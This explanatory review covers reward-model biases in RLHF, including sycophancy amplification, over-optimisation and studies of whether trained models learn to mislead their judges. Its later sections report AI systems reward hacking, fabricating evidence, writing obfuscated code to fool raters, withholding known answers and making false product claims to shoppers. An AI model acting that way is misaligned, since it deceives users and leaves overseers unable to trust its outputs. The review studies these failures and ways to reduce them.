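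The labels were identical, so they can't explain the difference between the two reward models. A bias missing from the preference data may therefore still appear in the rewards. Averages over several reward models, like those for jargon and length above, can also hide differences between the base models. The experiment doesn't show which model is closer to what people would say, and one-word replies are very different from ordinary answers.

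### Biases that a linear correction can remove

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including some of the highest-scoring ones available, and tried to correct their biases without retraining them. They judged the models by whether they preferred correct answers, and did not ask people to judge the same pairs. Their tests can therefore show that a bias reduces accuracy, but not whether raters share it.

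A reward model first converts a question and answer into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and then computes the score from that list. To find the part of the list associated with length, the researchers averaged the hidden states of long answers, averaged those of short answers, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, p, which they scaled to length 1. They then removed the component of each new hidden state h that lay along that direction:

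h_corrected = h − (p · h)p

The model computes its score from the corrected state. This works well if the model represents the feature along roughly one direction that carries little other useful information.

For length, the researchers used school maths problems. They paired each wrong answer with a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) and with a padded version of the same correct answer (about 480 words). The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the correct answer higher:

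| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long correct answer, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not distinguish correct from wrong answers of equal length, and it appeared to succeed with long answers only because it rewarded length. The newer models, trained on data chosen to stop them favouring long answers, had the opposite bias and often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The linear correction brought most of the models close to equal accuracy on short and long answers.

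Expressions of doubt produced a similar result. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, and the correction removed nearly all of this drop. On the maths problems, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a doubtful wrong answer above a confident wrong answer in only 0.7% of cases. Raters also tend to trust a confident tone, so the bias may partly come from people, but showing how much would require comparing the models with people on the same pairs.

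The models' preferences also depended on an answer's position in a list of options. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the newer models tended to favour the first. The correction reduced this bias in some models and barely affected it in others. None of these corrections did much harm to general performance. Applying the corrections for length, position and doubt together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

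### Agreement and style are harder to separate

Agreement with the user was more persistent. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. Depending on the model, the user's wrong answer got the highest score between 24% and 63% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a different kind of sycophancy, in which the flattering version mostly changed the tone. A reward model could match people's modest response to praise and still favour false answers because the user suggested them.

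The linear correction had mixed effects. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 50.0% to 36.2% on one set of general-knowledge questions but raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% on maths problems. The researchers could not reduce harmful agreement without reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems, probably because users are often right, so removing everything associated with agreement also removes information about correctness.

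The reward models were also sensitive to which language model an answer sounded like. The researchers calculated how probable each answer was under one language model compared with nine others, then correlated the result with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, which would account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how it ranked answers. The reward models may have picked up the styles of the systems that wrote their training data. Raters could share some of these preferences, but nobody tested this. Because style is tied to content and varies with the prompt, Fein and colleagues expect that no single linear correction would remove the effect.

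### What debiasing methods assume

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove biases by adding new examples to the training data. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the same winner. These examples taught the reward models not to prefer a worse answer because it has the feature. After further training on 500 to 1,000 of them per feature, plus ordinary examples in some cases, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and scores on a standard test of reward models hardly changed.

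Miscalibration fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The change for length was too small to distinguish from chance. Miscalibration rose slightly for lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%, though these changes could also be chance. The rise for lists, if real, could come from the method's assumption that adding a feature never turns the losing answer into the better one. People in the controlled pairs overwhelmingly preferred lists, so some losing answers may have become the better ones once a list was added.

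Other methods subtract the feature's estimated effect directly:

corrected reward = original reward − g × feature

Here g is how much the reward rises with the feature in some test set. Suppose a reward model gives a detailed answer an extra 0.8 for its length, and users value the detail at 0.5. Subtracting the full 0.8 removes a real preference of 0.5 along with the bias of 0.3. The developer has to decide beforehand how much of the 0.8 is legitimate, because the formula doesn't determine it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that anyone who targets a feature for removal declares it irrelevant to quality, whether or not it is.

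Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty on length. Its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average, but the confidence it expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when they trained without the penalty. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words, so a penalty on length discourages it. Measuring only length would have missed both changes. The researchers also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such side effects.

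Some methods try to avoid naming the unwanted feature. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can in principle find the relevant features by looking for the ones all raters use. If one rater responds to accuracy, detail and flattery, and another to accuracy, detail and length, the model would keep accuracy and detail. The proof assumes that every rater responds to all the features that matter and that no irrelevant feature influences all of them. The method could not distinguish a bias that all raters share from a real preference, and raters' trust in confident answers may be close to such a bias. In their experiments, Ng and colleagues tested only the easier problem, in which the researcher names the unwanted feature in advance.

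Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, assume instead that real preferences are the ones a few factors can capture. Their reward model builds each score from a small number of factors, and its training pushes the rest towards zero. They expect this to keep meaningful factors and suppress accidental ones, and they report that the resulting rewards are harder to over-optimise. The method doesn't require a list of biases in advance, but a strong preference for length could survive it, because length is a simple feature that every answer has.

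An automatic search for biases also needs a standard for what counts as a bias. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a system that proposes explanations for a reward model's scores and checks them by editing answers in both directions. It keeps an explanation as a possible bias only if the reward model's ranking of that pair also differed from the human preference. This is a sensible way to find artefacts, but by design it excludes biases inherited from raters. If raters preferred the flattering but false answer about the price and the reward model also scored it higher, the search would discard the pair.

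## Mathematical analysis: how optimisation enlarges a small bias

Raters' preference for agreement is small in the data researchers have examined, but a small bias in the reward can still have a large effect on the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user has stated or implied a false belief, and divide the answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. A policy's sycophancy is the probability that it agrees. Mistakes the model would make without any hint from the user don't count.

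### How training changes the share of agreeing answers

With a distance penalty of strength τ, RLHF ideally multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / τ). Shapira and colleagues write β for 1/τ, so each answer gets a weight of exp(β × reward), and a larger β means stronger optimisation. (Statisticians also use β for raters' consistency, which is a separate quantity.) A behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it have above-average weights. The exact change in its frequency is

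change = Cov(behaviour, exp(β × reward)) / average weight

The covariance, Cov, is positive when answers that show the behaviour tend to have high weights. An answer in this analysis either agrees or doesn't, so the formula simplifies to

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / average weight

where p is the share of the starting policy's answers that agree, m₁ is the average weight of agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average weight of correcting ones.

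Suppose 30% of the initial answers agree with a false belief, and every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one. At β = 1, a correcting answer has weight 1 and an agreeing one has weight exp(0.5), or 1.65. The average weight is 1.19, so agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65 / 1.19, or about 11 percentage points, to 41%. At β = 4, an agreeing answer has weight 7.4, and agreement rises to 76%.

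A reward gap of 0.5 means raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Even a gap of 0.24, about the largest for any single feature in Anthropic's helpfulness data, would raise agreement from 30% to 35% at β = 1 and to 53% at β = 4.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting policy almost always gives the same kind of answer. If only 2% of the initial answers agreed, the gap of 0.5 would raise agreement to about 3% at β = 1 and 13% at β = 4. A model that assigns high probability to its factual answers before RLHF therefore has some protection.

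When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, so agreement increases if agreeing answers earn more on average than correcting ones. Stronger optimisation gives more influence to rare answers with very high rewards, which can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while correcting answers earn 0 except for one in twenty, which is superb and earns 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average, and at β = 1 agreement rises from 30% to 37%. But at β = 2 it falls to 13%, because the superb corrections now make up most of the answers. A few agreeing answers with very high rewards could have the opposite effect.

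Best-of-N selection works similarly. If U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer, selection multiplies that answer's probability by N × U^(N−1). With N = 8, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.8 times as likely, and an answer at the median becomes one-sixteenth as likely. With N = 64, even an answer at the 90th percentile becomes less likely, while one at the 99th becomes 34 times as likely. The effect of a large N therefore depends on which kind of answer gets the very highest scores.

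### From raters' choices to the reward gap

To find out when raters' choices produce such a gap, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each pair, they take the probability P that a rater chooses the agreeing answer and convert it to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(P / (1 − P))

They then average the log-odds over all mixed pairs, weighting each answer by how often the starting policy gives it, to get the mixed-pair bias statistic. If the Bradley-Terry model describes raters' choices exactly, the statistic equals the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every mixed pair, the statistic is about 0.5.

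Averaging log-odds is different from counting which side wins more often, because log-odds grow quickly as preferences become lopsided. A 60% preference has log-odds of 0.41, while a 99% preference has log-odds of 4.6. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet its average log-odds are −0.09 (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6). Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement could win nearly every comparison and still have the lower average reward if its rare defeats were severe enough.

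In practice, these severe defeats may offer little protection. In the example, optimisation soon eliminates the absurd answers, and the mild ones that remain have higher rewards than the corrections. Agreement falls only while β is below about 0.1, and only slightly. At β = 1, it rises from 30% to 37%. The sign of the statistic predicts only the effect of very weak optimisation. To predict the effect of stronger optimisation, a developer needs to know the whole distribution of rewards.

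The statistic measures a preference for whatever the user believes, so it can be positive for users on both sides of a political question. Collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side would not remove this bias.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* has some of the closest real measurements. When users made false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by 23.4 percentage points. The difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons by raters in five countries. These figures come from counting wins and losses, so they aren't estimates of the statistic itself, but they suggest its sign could differ between datasets.

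### What the mathematics assumes

The theorems assume an ideal version of RLHF in which the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons and can give any score to any answer, training reaches the exact optimum, and someone can tell whether each answer agrees with the user.

Shapira and colleagues partly relax the assumption that the Bradley-Terry model fits. If every choice probability lies between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are wrong by ε on average, the reward gap is at least

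bias statistic − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

With probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of 2 percentage points, the correction is 0.22. A statistic of 0.5 would guarantee a gap of at least 0.28, but a statistic of 0.2 would guarantee nothing. One constructed example has inconsistent preferences among four answers. Its statistic is 0.32, even though the best-fitting reward model favours corrective answers by 0.07.

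Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tested the same reweighting on text that several people had rated, including summaries, translations and stories. They predicted how much the average human rating would rise as the weights shifted towards items with high scores from a proxy, which was either one of the raters or GPT-4o. If d is the KL divergence from the starting distribution, their formula is

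gain ≈ A√d + Bd

A depends on the covariance between the proxy's scores and the human ratings. When B is negative, the gain begins to level off. Estimates of A and B from 30% of the items predicted the gains on the rest more accurately than A alone.

These predictions covered only values of d up to 0.10, which is less optimisation than picking the better of two answers (d of about 0.19). When Choi and colleagues trained a policy with direct preference optimisation, it gained only about half as much as ideal reweighting would have at the same distance. Real training may therefore change sycophancy by a different amount than the formulas predict.

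### Tests on existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from tests such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA with a hint of the user's opinion added. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the assistant's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

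For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers. The answers written to support the user's view had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, a minority large enough to matter, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer.

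Next, the researchers split the prompts by the direction of this tilt and applied best-of-N to the answers of a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. This is partly to be expected, because the same reward model was used to measure the tilt and to pick the answers. The result is still informative because a tilt measured on answers written on instruction also predicted how sycophancy changed in another model's ordinary answers.

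They also found that a public model was more sycophantic after training with proximal policy optimisation than before it. This fits the theory too, but the evidence comes from one pair of models, and the researchers did not control the training.

The size of the tilt is uncertain, partly because the instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content. A reward model that scored an encouraging tone highly would then appear to favour agreement. The researchers acknowledge this, and they did not control for length. Some of the prompts also contain no false belief. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, and the published list of templates includes one in which the user suggests the correct answer. No human raters judged these answers, so the test can't show whether the reward models inherited the tilt from raters or acquired it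 in some other way.

### A penalty on agreement

If the reward gap causes the increase, a developer can cancel it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the worked example, λ is 0.5 at every β, and agreement stays at 30%. The penalty doesn't reduce sycophancy below its starting level. It reduces the probability of all agreeing answers by the same factor, so training can still improve the choice among agreeing answers and among correcting ones. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence, of all those that meet the limit, to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced.

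The right penalty generally depends on the prompt and on β. In the example with the superb corrections, λ is 0.33 at β = 1 and zero at β = 2. Calculating it separately for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers suggest using a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, chosen to keep the average agreement over those prompts constant. Some prompts would then get too much correction and others too little.

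To apply the penalty that Shapira and colleagues describe, a developer would need to detect when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. Agreement can be implicit, and a policy in training may learn to endorse beliefs in ways that a detector misses. Detecting when the user is wrong is at least as hard, but penalising all agreement would also penalise answers that confirm true beliefs. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, though they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

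Shapira and colleagues regard sycophancy as a feature of the preference data, so they also see a case for replacing raters' judgements with written rules or AI supervision. But AI judges can have the same bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Google's Gemma when it judged answers by the written principles for Anthropic's Claude. The fitted model rewarded sycophancy even though those principles discourage it. The paper also fitted a version that could not give undesirable behaviours a positive weight. This stops the model from directly rewarding sycophancy, but a developer has to list the undesirable behaviours first.

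An experiment in *From Preference Data to Personalization* shows how such a bias can pass into a policy. The researchers selected 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. They trained a small version of Llama under marking schemes that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the values emphasised. The effect is modest given that the values were chosen to produce it, and values picked at random changed agreement in both directions.

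### People who rate answers to their own questions

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. One reason raters might prefer an answer that agrees with the user is that they share the user's mistake. When a prompt expresses a sincere false belief, a rater who wrote the prompt always shares the mistake, whereas an independent rater may know better.

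Suppose people who hold a misconception choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If users who hold the misconception rate the answers to their own prompts, the log-odds for agreement are 1.39. If independent people rate those answers and one in five shares the misconception, they choose the agreeing answer 40% of the time, and the log-odds are −0.41. Training would therefore push the model towards agreement in the first case and away from it in the second.

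Nobody has tested this directly. The large preference for validation on false moral claims in Chatbot Arena is consistent with it, since people there usually judge answers to questions they typed themselves. But that collection also differs from the others in its questions, instructions and the models that wrote the answers. A proper test would have the users and independent raters judge the same pairs of answers. The conjecture doesn't cover raters who know the truth but prefer a supportive answer anyway, and independent rating might do little to change their choices.

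### Over-optimisation is a different problem

A policy can also get worse because the reward model predicts raters badly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons it had labelled, then optimised policies against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

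With d now standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted these curves:

best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2.5, or N of about 1,400, and falls back to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then checked it up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally produced better gold scores.

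They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra words have stopped helping. Ordinary random error in the scores would make the gains smaller than expected but, under simple assumptions, would not make the gold score fall.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the standard. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and found that the best achievable gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only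 40%. The trend persisted when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

In all these experiments, another model's judgement is the standard, so the gold score can't show whether the raters themselves were mistaken. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. In the worked example with a gap of 0.5, the reward model predicts raters perfectly, and the results look quite different:

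| β | Answers that agree | Average reward from raters | Answers that correct the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.15 | 70% |
| 1 | 41% | 0.21 | 59% |
| 4 | 76% | 0.38 | 24% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.49 | 2% |

Raters' approval rises all the way, with no peak to warn the developer that something has gone wrong. Accuracy falls from the start.

A penalty for distance from the starting policy also gives less protection here, because agreeing answers were common to begin with. Raising agreement from 30% to 76% requires a KL divergence of only 0.45, and even complete agreement requires only 1.2. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the answer that the reward model scores highest is a poor one that the starting policy gives only 2% of the time, and always giving it would require a divergence of 3.9. As optimisation gets stronger, average quality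 in that example first rises from 0.74 to about 0.86, as a common good answer replaces a common mediocre one, then falls towards 0.4.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares reward errors on rare and common outputs in a small exact model. When the faulty reward favoured rare, poor outputs, the true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 before falling to 0.40. When the largest error was on an output that was already common, the true reward fell from the start. Accuracy in the worked example falls immediately for the same reason, although the error there came from the raters.

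Developers can slow over-optimisation by collecting ratings of the policy's new answers and retraining the reward model on them. This helps because raters can reject strange outputs that the old reward model overvalued, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the benefit shrinks with each round. But if raters prefer answers that agree with them, they will favour those answers again.

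## Training experiments: do models learn to mislead their judges?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using people's choices between pairs of short video clips. About 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour, were enough to teach a robot to do a backflip. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), also reported that a robot meant to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the raters into thinking it was holding the object.

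Raters rewarded fake grasps because they looked real from that camera angle, not because the raters preferred them. The fake was also presumably easier to perform. Suppose that early in training a robot happens to perform the fake ten times as often as the real grasp. Raters who can't tell them apart give both the same reward, so under the ideal RLHF formula both become more common and the ratio stays at ten to one. The robot therefore misleads its judges even though it has no concept of deceiving them.

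OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters estimate depth. Supplying the missing information can also distinguish a judge who lacks information from one with a biased taste. If a rater preferred the flattering answer about the price because they hadn't done the sum, showing them the sum should change their choice, but it won't if they had already done the sum and valued encouragement more.

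Some raters have the information in front of them but no time to use it. These cases are harder to classify, and they are central to a dispute about whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

### Raters' accuracy before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested whether a policy could learn to fool real people, not just a reward model. They chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, 34 on average.

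They trained policies with about 7 billion parameters in three setups:

- For reading with a task-specific reward, the reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in the same kind of task.
- For reading with a general reward, it learned from comparisons in Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

The programming reward simulates raters' judgments because there weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. Their verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63, with passing the two easiest tests at 0.59, and with actual correctness at 0.49.

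The researchers then recruited 35 raters for reading, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students with Python experience for programming. Readers had the passage on screen and three minutes to decide. Programmers had ten minutes and could run tests. They judged answers to 250 questions per task from the policies before and after RLHF, without knowing which policy had written an answer, and earned more for correct verdicts. The table gives the change in how often they approved an answer, how often their verdict was wrong, and how often they approved a wrong answer:

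| Setup | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the setups. After training with the task-specific reward, raters did worse than if they had tossed a coin. RLHF had not simply made every answer more convincing, either. If about half the answers were correct, the figures for that setup imply that raters approved roughly 55% of correct answers before training and 48% afterwards, while their approval of wrong answers rose by 24 points. (This is only approximate, because the last column covers just the questions that both policies got wrong.)

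Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors when judging the trained policy, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. Raters didn't put in less effort either. Readers used their full three minutes for both policies, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained policy's wrong arguments were more consistent than the original policy's, which sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Both policies invented evidence, but raters found the trained policy's inventions more convincing. In programming, the trained policy wrote tangled, hard-to-read code with fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters look for first. Its faulty programs could pass every test a rater wrote, including tests not used in training.

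As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on correctness. These policies became more accurate, and raters' approval of their wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. But in the reading task, the control rewarded only the choice of answer, not the argument for it, and raters often found the explanations unconvincing. Policies trained this way would be unlikely to become persuasive even if the reward for the answer were flawed.

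### A reward model that never saw the story

In 2025, three other researchers reviewed the experiment's code and reran part of it. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. At first they reproduced the training result for the general reward on reading questions, with the reward rising while accuracy slipped. But the trained policy gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers. Even before RLHF, the policy had chosen B 88.5% of the time.

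The researchers concluded that the reward models were missing essential text. In both reading setups, the reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. An appendix to the original paper leaves the story out of its list of the task-specific reward model's inputs, but the main text does not discuss the omission.

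The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, so the policy saw only the opening. The researchers asked GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it judged that 88.6% of those used for training and 86.4% of those used for validation lacked the information needed to answer the questions. A policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the rest would be right about 56% of the time. RLHF therefore had almost no room to improve correctness on the reading task, so the lack of improvement there is weak evidence about RLHF.

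The researchers then gave the full stories to both the policy and the reward model. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs. They also got the policy to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose to about 70% as the reward increased, and the hacking disappeared.

The rerun covered only one of the three setups, and no people judged the new answers. The write-up also gives two different starting accuracies, 49% and 36%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The rerun changed several things at once, including the length of the stories, the model and the instructions. When the researchers shortened the stories again but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the original hacking did not return. This suggests that the full stories raised accuracy and that either the new model or the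 new instructions stopped the hacking.

The researchers also counted hacking only when the reward rose and accuracy fell. This excludes a policy whose arguments become more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance, even though such a policy could still mislead people. Only a new study with human raters could rule out that possibility.

They found less severe flaws in the programming setup. It cut off the descriptions of roughly a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun this training but said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

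### Is such a judge realistic?

The original team replied that they had withheld the story to imitate real supervision, because people in a hurry can't check a long article against every answer. They noted that earlier experiments had also kept the text from judges. They added that cutting off long inputs is common in training software, and that they had neither instructed the policy to deceive people nor directly rewarded it for doing so. Their critics answered that the earlier experiments had given judges something in place of the missing text, such as an opposing argument or a tool that verified quotations.

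The dispute is about whether a judge with no evidence is a fair model of a judge with too little time to use the evidence. Before RLHF, raters with the story on screen for three minutes reached the right verdict 57–59% of the time, which is not much better than guessing and supports the original team. But a majority of 101 independent raters who are each right 58% of the time would be right about 95% of the time. A reward model could learn from many hurried verdicts in a similar way, unless the raters shared the same mistakes, but it would have to read the story to learn to check answers against it.

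Another reason the task-specific reward model is an odd stand-in for a hurried judge is that its training data came from people in an earlier study who were asked to do their best without a time limit.

Even so, the human raters, who had the story, approved many more wrong answers after RLHF than before. The experiment shows that training against a judge who can't check facts can produce arguments that fool people who could have checked them. It doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF creates such a judge. The programming setup is more informative on that point because Wen and colleagues based its reward on how raters really test programs. But its statistical support is weaker, with only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049 for the rise in their errors.

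A better test would be to train a reward model on hurried raters' verdicts while giving the model the full stories. A new group of hurried raters would then judge the output of a policy trained on that reward.

### Judges that have the evidence but lack the ability

A judge can also fail when it has all the evidence. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini family on difficult maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw the whole question and the written solution, but not the trained model's private reasoning. The question gave it enough information to work out the answer, but it solved only about two-thirds of the problems when the researchers tested it on them.

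As training continued, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with whether the solutions were correct. Hacking therefore doesn't require anyone to hide evidence from the judge. But the judge was an AI, and people may not make the same mistakes.

To help the judge, Kenton and colleagues then trained the same policy to play a second role, a critic that attacks the solution before the judge decides. The critic's reward is the share of the judge's votes that the solution fails to win. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on the correct answers. The greater benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This matters because developers can't see where accuracy peaks on tasks without known answers, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

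Some of that stability may come from slower training, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train solutions. Slower training alone would not obviously explain the higher peak. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think that training debaters without such limits will probably lead them to hack the judge.

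Making the judge stricter can lead models to withhold answers they know. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examined what two models learned from four AI judges. At the judges' default threshold for accepting an answer, the models learned 7–19 wrong answers that the judge had rewarded for every 100 training questions. A stricter threshold reduced this to about one, but the models then withheld 20–44 answers they knew for every 100 new questions. When one judge rejected a correct answer, most of the others also rejected it in 61–88% of cases, so a panel of these judges would have repeated many of the mistakes.

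A judge can be hard to persuade and still be bad at judging evidence. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained to change another model's beliefs about historical criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. The reward was the change in belief after three rounds plus a small bonus for correct formatting, with nothing for honesty. The trial records made it possible to recognise invented evidence. Training increased the use of misleading tactics, and the increase was larger when the listener was harder to persuade. One possible reason is that honest arguments stop working sooner on a stubborn listener, so the model has more to gain from dishonest ones.

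### Ratings that come before the outcome

Even careful raters can't check what hasn't happened yet. A shopper usually rates a conversation with an assistant before finding out whether the recommended product is suitable. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied this with simulated customers who couldn't see the products' specifications and had to ask the assistant about them. It scored buying nothing as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1. The score for buying a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

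When the assistant trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation, simulated satisfaction rose while the value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

The researchers instead simulated what happened after the purchase and collected the rating then. The simulation doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer. The assistant therefore gains nothing by raising false hopes.

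They then tested two trained assistants on 200 people recruited through Prolific. One had learned from immediate ratings and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
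| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

The first group's ratings fell by more than a point after the raters learned whether the product met their requirements. The same people were rating the same conversation, so their high initial ratings reflected missing information rather than a preference for false claims. The robot hand's raters also lacked information, in their case because of the camera angle, whereas these raters lacked it because they gave their first ratings too early.

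The human study did not include an assistant without this extra training. It shows that one kind of training led to better purchases than the other, but only the simulations show that training on immediate ratings made an assistant worse than it was at the start. The raters used for training were language models, and the 200 people in the human study chose from a few set questions and read answers written in advance.

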